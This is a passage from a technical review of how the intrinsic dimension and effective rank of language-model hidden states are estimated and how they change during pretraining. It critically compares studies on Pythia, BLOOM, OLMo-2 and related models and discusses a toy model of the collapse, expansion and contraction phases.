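$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

A mean log ratio of 0.05 between the distances to a point's second and first neighbours gives a dimension of 20. The second neighbour is then typically only about 5 per cent farther away than the first, compared with about 65 per cent on a flat sheet, where the mean is 0.5. The density of points cancels out of the ratio, so it may vary across the cloud as long as it is roughly even around each point, out to its second neighbour.

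Facco and colleagues used a slightly different procedure. They sorted the ratios, plotted −ln(1 − *F*) against ln μ, where *F* is the fraction of ratios up to that value, and took the slope of a line through the origin. They also dropped the largest 10 per cent of the ratios, because a few isolated points can distort the fit. Dropping them changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16 on a 20-dimensional data set with many outliers, but made almost no difference on a 14-dimensional cube.

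Other estimators use more neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel averages the log ratios of the distance to the *k*-th neighbour to the distance to each nearer one. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) presents GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to ratios of distances to farther neighbours. GRIDE is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN, and changing which neighbours it uses shows how the dimension varies with scale.

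TwoNN is related to the linear measures when the cloud is Gaussian, the case that *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) studies. The squared distance between two random points is then a weighted sum of squared normal variables. A scaled chi-squared distribution with the same mean and variance can approximate this sum, and its number of degrees of freedom equals the participation ratio. But the approximation can be poor for very small distances, such as those between nearest neighbours, so TwoNN can give a different number.

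### Coherent and shuffled text

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared linear and nonlinear dimension on text whose complexity they controlled. They wrote a grammar for 17-word sentences with 12 variable slots, such as a nationality, a job and an animal, and 50 possible words for each slot. In one version, they picked the word for each slot independently. In the others, they picked words jointly for groups of two, three or four neighbouring slots, leaving six, four or three independent choices. With groups of three, for example, "strong Thai doctor" could occur but "strong French doctor" could not. Each word had the same frequency in all versions.

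They also made a copy of each version with the words in every sentence shuffled. For each of the eight resulting data sets, they drew five samples of 10,000 sentences and collected the last token's hidden state at every layer of Pythia, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and defined linear dimension as the number of directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance.

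In the fully trained models, both intrinsic and linear dimension were higher for sentences with more independent choices. Shuffling reduced intrinsic dimension to a low, narrow range but increased linear dimension. Linear dimension also rose with the gzip-compressed size of the data set, with rank correlations of 0.86 or more in seven of the nine models, all except Pythia 70M and 160M. Intrinsic dimension showed no such relation. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension its meaning.

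The contrast is clear, but the interpretation goes further than the experiment supports. Shuffling changes the last content word as well as the meaning. That word is always a job in the coherent sentences but can come from any slot in the shuffled ones, which alone could spread the last token's hidden states over more directions. TwoNN also does not simply recover the number of free choices. Its estimates for the freest and most constrained coherent sentences differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only nine. This is not surprising, since a choice among 50 unrelated words need not lie along a single dimension.

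As models got wider, intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens, while linear dimension grew in proportion to width and reached the thousands. This growth may be partly due to the 99 per cent threshold. If the eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1, reaching the threshold takes about 1,890 of 2,048 directions and about 3,750 of 4,096, so doubling the width nearly doubles the count even though the eigenvalues decay at the same rate.

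A participation ratio can be lower than TwoNN's estimate for the same data, because it is not the dimension of the flat space that contains the data. For example, the last spectrum in the table has 21 directions and a participation ratio of 1.56, and TwoNN's estimate for a Gaussian cloud with that spectrum should approach 21 as the sample grows. Lee and colleagues also computed participation ratios, but chose not to interpret them because they were lower than TwoNN's estimates for coherent text. This looked like a contradiction because a curved surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it.

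### How many samples, and of what?

A matrix with *n* rows has at most *n* nonzero singular values, and centring lowers that limit by one. With 200 texts, no linear count can exceed 200, even if the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. Billa measured effective rank in Pythia on separate sets of prompts for different abilities, with 200 prompts for arithmetic but only 26 for logic and 16 for learning from examples in the prompt. The order of the sets by effective rank was the same in Pythia 160M and 410M. Some of that agreement could come from the sizes of the sets, since the smallest sets have the lowest limits in both models.

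Small samples lower the count well before it reaches the ceiling. For a Gaussian cloud, the measured participation ratio follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 67 with 200 samples and about 99 with 10,000. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images. Li and colleagues used 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and reported that roughly 10,000 samples are needed. When they varied the number and length of the texts for OLMo-2 1B, the rises and falls in its curve remained.

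Nearest-neighbour estimates have no such ceiling, but they depend on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. This check is weaker in high dimensions, because subsampling changes the scale less. In 20 dimensions, ten times as many points bring neighbours only about 11 per cent closer.

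The direction of the error is hard to predict. Facco and colleagues found that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of Gaussian clouds and of cubes with sharp edges, while Hadfield reports underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. A change between checkpoints is therefore more reliable than any single value, although the error could change if training alters the shape of the cloud of representations.

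Dimension can vary widely within a cloud of hidden states, and a single estimate doesn't show this variation. *Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state, using 60,000 tokens from the last layer of RoBERTa. On a set of dialogues, the middle half of the estimates ran from about 5.5 to 8, and no single dimension fitted the whole cloud. Dimension also depends on both the model and the text. After fine-tuning on dialogues, the estimates fell clearly on new dialogues but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text.

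The choice of tokens matters for a similar reason. Razzhigaev and colleagues shuffle the hidden states before batching them for TwoNN, so a token's nearest neighbour may be the same word elsewhere or a word from the same passage. Lee and colleagues keep only the last token of each sentence, so every neighbour comes from a different sentence. Pooling tokens can also produce exact duplicates, because two texts that begin with the same words have identical hidden states until they diverge. The distance *r₁* is then zero and the ratio has no finite value, so duplicates must be removed first, as in *Less is More*.

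Measured dimensionality also varies by layer. In a four-layer model that Billa trained on arithmetic and other small tasks, the effective rank for modular arithmetic at one early checkpoint was 8.2 after the first layer and 1.7 after the last. An average over layers could stay constant while dimensionality rises in some layers and falls in others.

### What it costs

Most of the computation in measuring dimensionality goes into running the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, passing 15,000 texts of 512 tokens through one checkpoint takes about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Computing a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and finding its eigenvalues takes roughly 10¹² operations. When the width doubles, the matrix takes four times as much memory, and finding its eigenvalues takes about eight times as much work. Li and colleagues ran each of their models on a single graphics processor.

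TwoNN needs distances between all pairs of points, unless the software uses an approximate search. That is 50 million pairs for 10,000 points and 1.8 billion for 60,000. Lee and colleagues took a few hours to collect the hidden states for each combination of model and data set, and about another half hour to estimate the intrinsic dimension. Effective rank takes less time to compute than statistics based on gradients. On a model with 405,000 parameters, Billa needed about one second per checkpoint for effective rank and 85 seconds for the corresponding rank of the gradients.

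### The other "intrinsic dimension"

In research on fine-tuning, the same term means something else. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers one has to adjust to teach a pretrained model a new task. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short vector *z*, which a fixed random projection *P* spreads over all the weights:

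$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

The intrinsic dimension in this sense is the shortest length of *z* that reaches 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough for a paraphrase recognition task. Finding this dimension takes many fine-tuning runs with different lengths of *z*, whereas TwoNN requires no training.

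Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps on six tasks. The number of parameters needed for fine-tuning fell steadily during pretraining. Reports that intrinsic dimension rises early in pretraining describe the hidden states instead. Both findings can be true because a model can become easier to fine-tune while its hidden states spread over more dimensions.

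## Does intrinsic dimension really rise and then fall?

The claim that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls comes from the study in which Razzhigaev and colleagues also tracked the top-direction share. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the hidden states at each layer, on the same Wikipedia text, for checkpoints of six models: BLOOM with 560 million, 1.1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B, and TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then averaged the estimates over the layers for each checkpoint. This average rose sharply early in training and declined later, while the models' performance kept improving. The researchers suggest that a model first spreads information over more dimensions and then compresses it into more compact concepts.

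TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher intrinsic dimension than BLOOM-1.1B both at its peak and at the end of training, although the two have about the same number of parameters. The models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause. TinyLlama has wider hidden states (2,048 coordinates against 1,536), does not tie its weights and was trained on almost nine times as much text. BLOOM's training text was also only partly in English.

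Razzhigaev and colleagues add that neither the growth nor the decline correlates with the length of the learning-rate warmup. Six models can't test this well, since four of them share a warmup of 375 million tokens and the other two have warmups of 3 and 4 billion. For BLOOM, though, the step counts support the claim. The two smallest BLOOM models used batches of about half a million tokens and finished warmup after roughly 700 steps. Their earliest public checkpoints are from step 1,000, so any rise between those checkpoints came after warmup. The learning rate then fell for the rest of the run, to a thirtieth of its peak in BLOOM-560M and a tenth in Pythia-2.8B, and a late decline in dimension could still depend on this decay.

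### Dimension by layer

In a trained transformer, intrinsic dimension depends strongly on depth, so an average over layers can change for several reasons. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension in versions of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. They used the estimator GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to farther neighbours, and for each model, text collection and layer they chose a range of neighbours over which the estimate stayed stable.

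Intrinsic dimension peaked in the tens in all five models. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output was smaller, except in OLMo, where it was as high as the first. The peak comes from training and depends on the input being real language, since untrained models had no peak and, in trained models, the dimension stayed low at every layer when the text was shuffled.

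An average over layers can rise and then fall even if no single layer does both. Suppose a 30-layer model starts with a dimension of 12 at every layer. Early in training, ten layers rise to 24, forming a peak across the layers and lifting the average to 16. Later, those ten stay at 24 while the other twenty drop to 6, and the average returns to 12.

Something close to a rise and fall happens in ESM-2, a transformer that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN to five checkpoints of the 650-million-parameter version. By step 10,000, a peak had formed in the early layers, while the rest of the network still looked untrained. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the dimension of the middle layers fell substantially, and that of the last layers rose towards its value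 at the input. By step 500,000, the peak had risen slightly and the middle layers had fallen slightly further. The finished model has a peak of about 25, followed by a long stretch of layers between 5 and 7. An average over layers would probably rise and then fall during training, although the peak itself never shrank.

The early peak also appeared first in iGPT-L, a transformer that generates images piece by piece. Later in training, a dip about 40 per cent of the way through the network deepened while a second peak grew in the last third, so the average across layers could have risen or fallen. Neither model reads text, and Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each sequence instead of using only the last one. Their curves show that a layer average can hide opposing changes at different depths, but they can't show that this happened in BLOOM.

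Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a lower dimension means more refined concepts. The layer profiles of ESM-2 and iGPT fit this suggestion, since Valeriani and colleagues found that information about protein families and image classes emerged as the dimension came down from its peak. In text models, however, Cheng and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on each layer were most accurate, or close to it, at detecting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences within the peak. Across their five models and three text collections, a higher peak also went with slightly better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of −0.46 with the prediction error, p = 0.09). Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours. For text, there is little reason to assume that a lower dimension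 is an improvement.

### Other curves from Pythia

Most of the independent evidence on text models comes from Pythia. Lee and colleagues applied TwoNN at every layer of the 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. The dimension first fell, dropping sharply just before step 1,000, and then moved to different levels in different layers. They saw this transition with sentences from their artificial grammar, shuffled sentences and extracts from the Pile, Pythia's training data. Their linear count of dimensions changed abruptly at about the same time.

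Lee and colleagues do not report a late decline in intrinsic dimension. The gap in dimension between their least and most constrained sentences also levelled off. If later training had compressed all the hidden states by a common factor, this gap should have shrunk.

The early drop falls within Pythia's warmup of about 1,430 steps, so it does not contradict the remark by Razzhigaev and colleagues about a later turn. A similar drop in the small BLOOM models could have come before their first public checkpoints, in which case the paper's BLOOM curves would not show it.

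Cheng and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The dimension grew at all layers until it reached its final profile at step 143,000, and the profile became more sharply peaked. They found no fall, but they could have missed the early drop that Lee and colleagues found in the same model if their checkpoints skipped most of the first thousand steps.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) covered more sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ten checkpoints each. They applied GRIDE to the last token of two kinds of prompt. One asked for a sum or a product, and the other gave the year a war began and left the last two digits of its final year blank. On the arithmetic prompts, models of all sizes converged on a hump-shaped profile. On the year prompts, the smaller models showed a hump and the larger ones changed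 little.

Joshi and colleagues report that the dimension increases early in training, and that across layers it peaks in the middle of the network and decreases towards the output. They report no fall later in training. Their prompts are also very narrow. The arithmetic template allows at most 5,000 different questions per operation, which differ only in two numbers, so the curves may not hold for ordinary text. They also have no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so they would miss any brief change in that interval.

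| Study | Models followed through training | Estimator | Vectors | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | four BLOOM sizes, Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B | TwoNN, averaged over layers | pooled tokens, Wikipedia | sharp rise, later decline |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | TwoNN, by layer | last token, artificial sentences and the Pile | sharp drop before step 1,000, then layers diverge |
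| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | GRIDE, by layer | last token, three text collections | growth at all layers |
| Joshi and colleagues | Pythia, 14M to 6.9B | GRIDE, by layer | last token, arithmetic and year prompts | a hump over depth forms |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 650M, iGPT-L | TwoNN, by layer | average over tokens, proteins and images | early-layer peak forms, then middle layers compress |

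### The spread across layers in 21 runs

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, November 2026) covers many more training runs but measures something else. Kim took vectors from inside the feed-forward blocks, just before the last matrix maps them back to the width of the residual stream. For each layer, Kim counted the principal directions needed to reconstruct these vectors with an average cosine of 0.99 to the originals, then divided by the number of coordinates. Kim calls this intrinsic dimensionality, but it is a linear count. Through training, Kim tracked the standard deviation of these fractions across layers, which is high when the fractions differ widely and zero when they are equal.

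Kim computed this spread for 21 pretraining runs, with five to eight checkpoints each. It rose from the first checkpoint in 20 of them. After its peak, it fell by more than 10 per cent in ten runs and stayed within 10 per cent of the peak in the other eleven. The split largely follows model family. (MAP-Neo is a family of open bilingual models, and MAP-Neo-SL refers to its versions with fewer than a billion parameters.)

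| Family | Runs | Runs in which the spread later fell by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 560M to 7.1B | 5 | 5 |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 3 | 3 |
| MAP-Neo-7B | 1 | 1 |
| MAP-Neo-SL, 250M to 980M | 3 | 1 |
| Amber | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 8 | 0 |

The largest declines in spread were 60 per cent in OLMo-2-1B and 53 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. How long a model trained relative to its size does not explain which runs declined. Kim divided each run's tokens by 20 times the number of parameters, since about 20 tokens per parameter is a common estimate of the best use of a fixed amount of computing. OLMo-2-7B ended at 28 times the recommended amount. The two smallest Pythia models ended at 214 and 93 times and showed no decline, while several other models passed their peak before reaching the recommended amount.

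Kim suggests the learning-rate schedule, the data or the architecture as possible causes. The timing does not clearly support the schedule as the cause. In MAP-Neo-7B, the spread fell during the final decay phase of training. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell during the long first stage, and the short second stage, which takes the learning rate down to zero, changed it by less than 1 per cent. The eight Pythia runs share a design and a body of training text, so they are closer to one observation of a training recipe than to eight independent ones. The same is true of the five BLOOM runs.

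The spread in dimension between layers can fall whether the average dimension rises or falls. If a model has three layers that need 40, 80 and 40 per cent of their directions, and the middle layer drops to 60 per cent, the spread halves and the average falls from 53 to 47 per cent. If the outer layers rise to 60 per cent instead, the spread also halves, but the average rises to 67 per cent. Kim's statistic can't distinguish these two cases.

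The average can also move in the opposite direction from the nearest-neighbour estimates. Kim found that the feed-forward vectors need about 91 per cent of their directions on average in a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 61 per cent in the trained model. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in Pythia-6.9B was higher after training than before it.

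### How general are the rise and the fall?

Razzhigaev and colleagues saw intrinsic dimension rise in three model families, and Cheng and colleagues saw it rise at all layers of Pythia-6.9B with a different estimator and different text. The rise may not begin at the first step, though, because a sharp drop came before it in three sizes of Pythia.

The evidence for a late fall in intrinsic dimension comes from layer averages reported by Razzhigaev and colleagues. Four of their six models are versions of BLOOM, and Kim's results suggest that BLOOM may be unusual, or at least different from Pythia. The layers became more alike late in training in all five of Kim's BLOOM runs, but not to the same degree in any of the Pythia runs. This could reflect a late compression that depends on the training recipe, although Kim's statistic can't confirm it.

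The remaining case, Pythia-2.8B, is harder to explain. It was trained on the same data in the same order as Pythia-6.9B, where Cheng and colleagues found only growth in intrinsic dimension. Averaging over layers can't explain the difference, because if the dimension grows at every layer, the average grows too. Model size is a possible but not very likely cause, since Lee and colleagues found similar curves at 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

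The choice of tokens seems the most plausible explanation. Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled tokens, so many nearest neighbours may share a word or a passage. If tokens that share a word or passage cluster more tightly late in training, TwoNN will increasingly measure the variation within those clusters. Cheng and colleagues kept one token per sequence, which removes most of these neighbours. This conjecture would be easy to test by applying both sampling methods to the same Pythia-2.8B checkpoints.

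The text may matter as well, since Joshi and colleagues got different training curves from the same models with arithmetic prompts and with year prompts. The choice of estimator is less likely to matter. Razzhigaev and colleagues got correlated results when they tried two other local estimators on some of their models. Lee and colleagues got nearly identical results with TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator, and Joshi and colleagues saw similar trends with TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE.

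## What are the three phases of effective rank, and what could cause them?

The nearest-neighbour studies give conflicting results on whether intrinsic dimension falls late in training, even within the Pythia family. Effective rank follows a more consistent pattern. Li and colleagues found that it falls, rises and falls again in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 1B and 7B. They link these phases to what the models can do and explain them with a very small mathematical model. The evidence for the three phases is stronger than the evidence for either the links or the explanation.

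### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues took their 15,000 texts from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned English web pages. When the spectrum of the final-layer, last-token states flattens, effective rank rises and the spectral decay exponent falls, so the two curves show much the same change.

Effective rank first collapses rapidly as variance concentrates along a few dominant directions. This collapse coincides with the learning-rate warmup, which takes up about 1 per cent of a Pythia run and 0.2 per cent of OLMo-2 7B's. Effective rank then expands two- to threefold, and later contracts as variance concentrates again. Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking", but the plainer names collapse, expansion and contraction don't suggest that a model is looking for anything. The same sequence appeared with texts from other sources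 and at intermediate layers.

At step 1,000, halfway through its warmup, OLMo-2 7B continued descriptive sentences with loops, in one case repeating the word "dark" dozens of times. By step 920,000 it wrote mostly coherent prose. Li and colleagues present the loops as a symptom of the collapse, but their examples come from only these two checkpoints, and a model trained on fewer than 5 billion tokens would probably produce loops regardless of its effective rank.

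There may be more than three phases. Effective rank in OLMo-2 7B rises again late in its run of 4 trillion tokens, and Li and colleagues suggest that longer training could add further phases. Something similar may happen in OLMo-2 1B. Among the checkpoints they fine-tuned, they report that those with more pretraining had a higher effective rank. The Pythia runs stop at 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the OLMo-2 7B run, so their contraction may look final only because training ended.

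Effective rank also changes after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose during training on example answers and on preferences between pairs of answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On competition mathematics problems, reinforcement learning improved results when the model had 16 attempts at each problem but worsened them when it had 256, which is consistent with the model producing a narrower range of answers.

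Other groups have since found parts of the same sequence. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The effective rank of its last-token states rose early and fell later, at times and by amounts that varied between groups of layers. They don't describe an initial collapse, but they saved a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps, so they could have missed a short one.

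Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the participation ratio of the tokens within single long documents, excluding the first few tokens and any with unusually long vectors. They note a similar fall and recovery in this ratio during training, which suggests that the collapse is not limited to last tokens and does not depend on massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the way successive layers change the hidden states also shifted abruptly between steps 256 and 512, well before warmup ended.

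The learning rate is a plausible cause because of the coincidence with warmup, but it is unlikely to be the only one. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracks effective rank while models train on time series (sequences of numerical measurements). A model with random initial weights went through a collapse and then an expansion, while one that had already learned language seemed to skip the collapse. This suggests that random initial weights are part of the cause.

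### Phrase counts and trivia questions

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with simple counts from its training data. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed the previous *n* − 1 tokens in a body of text. The ∞-gram version uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the data. Suppose the text ends in "the longest river in Bolivia is the". If that phrase never occurs in the data, the method drops the first word and keeps shortening the phrase until it finds a match, perhaps at "in Bolivia is the". It then calculates the probabilities from the tokens that followed the shorter phrase in the data.

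For each question in TriviaQA, a large factual dataset, both models compute the probability of the correct answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Li and colleagues use the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities to measure how closely the language model follows the counts, which they call distributional memorization. Nearly 89 per cent of the matched phrases were five tokens or shorter, so the measure mostly reflects agreement with the statistics of short phrases.

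In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this agreement rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time the agreement levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science questions, rose through both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-phrase statistics during the expansion and longer-range dependencies during the contraction.

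The timing is suggestive, but TriviaQA is weak evidence for the conclusion. Answering its short questions without a supporting document mostly requires remembering facts, which could equally be called memorisation. The two curves also aren't independent, since both depend on how much probability Pythia assigns to correct answers from the same set of questions. Once a model starts to favour correct answers that short phrases do not predict, its accuracy goes up and its agreement with the counts stops rising, whatever happens to effective rank.

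Li and colleagues also report negative correlations between SciQ accuracy and effective rank, from −0.62 to −0.89 in six models. But the relationship can't be negative throughout training, because SciQ accuracy and effective rank both rose during the expansion. The correlations are probably negative because many of the checkpoints came from the contraction. Judging from the p-values, there were about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model. Neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values indicate. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

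*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) puts the stages in the opposite order, with a model first relying on a global geometric structure that supports generalisation, then moving smoothly towards memorisation as that structure breaks down. Part of the disagreement may come from how memorisation is defined, since Li and colleagues' measure counts a model as memorising when it follows common phrases, which is quite different from storing individual texts. A curve of effective rank is not enough on its own to establish either order.

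### Removing the largest directions

The SciQ ablation by Li and colleagues, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, suggests that Pythia 1B and the other five models don't depend on the leading directions. They should depend on them if the contraction improved models by concentrating useful information there.

| Model | Accuracy with all directions | Change without the top 10 | Change without the top 50 | Accuracy with only the top 10 | Accuracy with only the top 50 |
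|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | +0.011 | −0.003 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.866 | −0.011 | −0.007 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.884 | −0.004 | −0.011 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | −0.003 | +0.010 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.953 | −0.010 | +0.001 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the 50 largest directions lowers Pythia 1B's accuracy by only 0.003. If its eigenvalues followed a power law with an exponent of 1, those 50 would hold 55 per cent of the variance. Keeping only the ten largest directions gives accuracy below chance in all six models, and far below it in OLMo-2 7B, so these directions may carry information that favours wrong answers. One possible reason is that they favour frequent words, as do the last-layer coordinates that Macocco and colleagues found.

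So one can't infer a model's capability from its dominant directions. A contraction that moves variance into the top ten directions could leave the answers to these questions unchanged, and the improvement during the same period could come from small changes in directions that barely affect effective rank. The test is limited, though, because a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank four options, so anything that raises all four scores equally has no effect on the result. Repeating the ablation on TriviaQA, with checkpoints from before and after the peak in effective rank, would be more informative and could show whether the contraction changes which directions a model needs.

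### A model small enough to solve

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from a highly simplified model. A linear map turns each input into a feature vector of *d* numbers, which represents the final hidden state. A second matrix turns the features into one score per class, where the classes represent vocabulary items, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, the same loss as in next-token prediction, by plain gradient descent. All inputs are orthogonal, so a change that improves one example's features leaves the other examples' features unchanged.

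Let *F* hold the features, with one row per example, and *W* the class vectors, with one column per class. *E* holds the errors, which are the correct labels (1 or 0) minus the predicted probabilities. With very small steps and learning rate η, gradient descent gives

$$\dot F = \eta\, E\, W^{\top}, \qquad \dot W = \eta\, F^{\top} E$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Each example's features move towards the vector of the correct class and away from the others. Each class vector moves towards the features of its own examples.

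Frequent classes separate first because their class vectors and features grow faster. If we ignore the small pushes from other classes, the features of each example in a class change at the rate η*w*, where *w* is the class vector. For a class with *n* examples, the sum of their features, *s*, therefore changes at the rate η*nw*, while *w* changes at the rate η*s*. Both grow exponentially at the rate η√*n*. If one class has 100 examples and another has 4, the first has five times the growth rate, so by the time it has grown a thousandfold, the other has grown only about fourfold. This holds only at the start, while the predicted probabilities are still nearly uniform. Li and colleagues prove a looser result, an upper limit on the initial growth that is proportional to the size of the largest class.

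They also prove a result about directions. The difference between *F*ᵀ*F* and *WW*ᵀ stays constant during training. If it starts at zero, the features and the class vectors have the same singular values σᵢ along the same directions, and these change according to

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

where *gᵢ* measures how well the current errors line up with direction *i*. The factor σᵢ appears because the features move along combinations of class vectors. If the class vectors extend 3 units along one axis and 0.1 along another, an equally well-aligned error moves the features 30 times as far along the first. Li and colleagues infer that new information tends to go into directions that are already large.

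However, proportional growth alone can't lower effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by half, to 3 and 1.5, the gap between them widens, but the two directions still hold 80 and 20 per cent of the variance. For effective rank to fall, the direction with the larger singular value has to grow by a larger factor, so its *gᵢ* must be larger too. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the evidence that it happens comes from simulation.

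In the simulation, the frequent classes separate first, while the features and class vectors align. The features then spread out in both dimensions as predictions for the frequent classes become more confident, and effective rank rises. Next the rare classes start to separate, but no unused direction is left, so they have to share the existing ones. After about 200 steps, the larger eigenvalue grows faster than the smaller one and effective rank falls.

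Li and colleagues then removed the conditions one at a time. When the classes were equally common, effective rank rose and did not fall again. The same happened when they gave four classes three feature dimensions, which are enough to place four points equally far apart, at the corners of a tetrahedron. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, effective rank rose quickly and then levelled off. When they combined squared error with skewed classes, the model learned only the most frequent classes.

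### What the toy model leaves unexplained

Nearly every real language model meets all three conditions. Token frequencies are highly skewed, the loss is cross-entropy, and the hidden representations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens (2,048 versus about 50,000 in Pythia 1B). The conditions therefore can't explain why some models contract more than others.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino compared four runs with the same architecture, vocabulary and web text. One started from random weights, and the others first trained briefly on formal logical derivations, on strings of matched brackets, or on simple algorithms such as sorting. During the contraction, the run that started with logic reached a much lower effective rank than the others, yet it and the brackets run both finished with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07. The skew, the bottleneck and the loss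 function were the same in all four runs, so something else affects the depth of the contraction. The logic run also had the best score on 17 small tasks, 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the run from random weights. But each condition had only one full run, and better starting weights could have caused both the higher scores and the deeper contraction.

In the 108 small language models that Kulkarni and colleagues measured, the effective ranks of the final hidden states and the unembedding matrix were hardly correlated. This casts doubt on the toy model's prediction that the two ranks are equal, which follows from the features and class vectors having the same singular values. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and nothing between the features and the class vectors. Language models use Adam and a final normalisation step, and either could make the singular values differ.

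The toy model has only one layer of features, directly below the output, so it doesn't explain why the phases also appear in the middle of a transformer, where many more layers separate the hidden states from the vocabulary. It also doesn't predict how large the changes should be. Its example has two eigenvalues, so effective rank can't exceed 2 and therefore can't triple. The model doesn't explain the second expansion in OLMo-2 7B either.

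Perhaps the most serious simplification is that no input resembles another. The model therefore has no counterpart of a phrase, a long-range dependency or generalisation to new text. It may explain why a spectrum widens and narrows, but it does not support the claim that a language model learns phrases in one phase and longer contexts in the next.

### Condensation of the weights

In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) analyse a transformer whose weights all start very close to zero. At first, the loss depends almost entirely on the product of the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on, and the two feed-forward matrices. These three matrices grow first, while the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, hardly change. As the value matrix grows, its parts line up along a single direction, which is called condensation.

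Once the first three matrices have almost stopped changing, the query and key matrices begin to grow according to

$$\dot W_Q = M\, W_K, \qquad \dot W_K = M^{\top} W_Q$$

with a nearly constant matrix *M*. Growth is fastest along the largest singular direction of *M*. If its two largest singular values are 3 and 1, then after three units of time the first direction has grown about 400 times as much as the second. Relative to their size, both matrices approach rank one. The proof covers a single layer and a task with two classes, but Chen and Luo saw the same order of events in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, without layer normalisation.

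Condensation could contribute to the early collapse of hidden states, because matrices with few effective directions can add only a few directions to the residual stream. The second stage is harder to connect with the later contraction, because low-rank query and key matrices restrict the features attention uses to select tokens but don't directly restrict how many directions the hidden states use.

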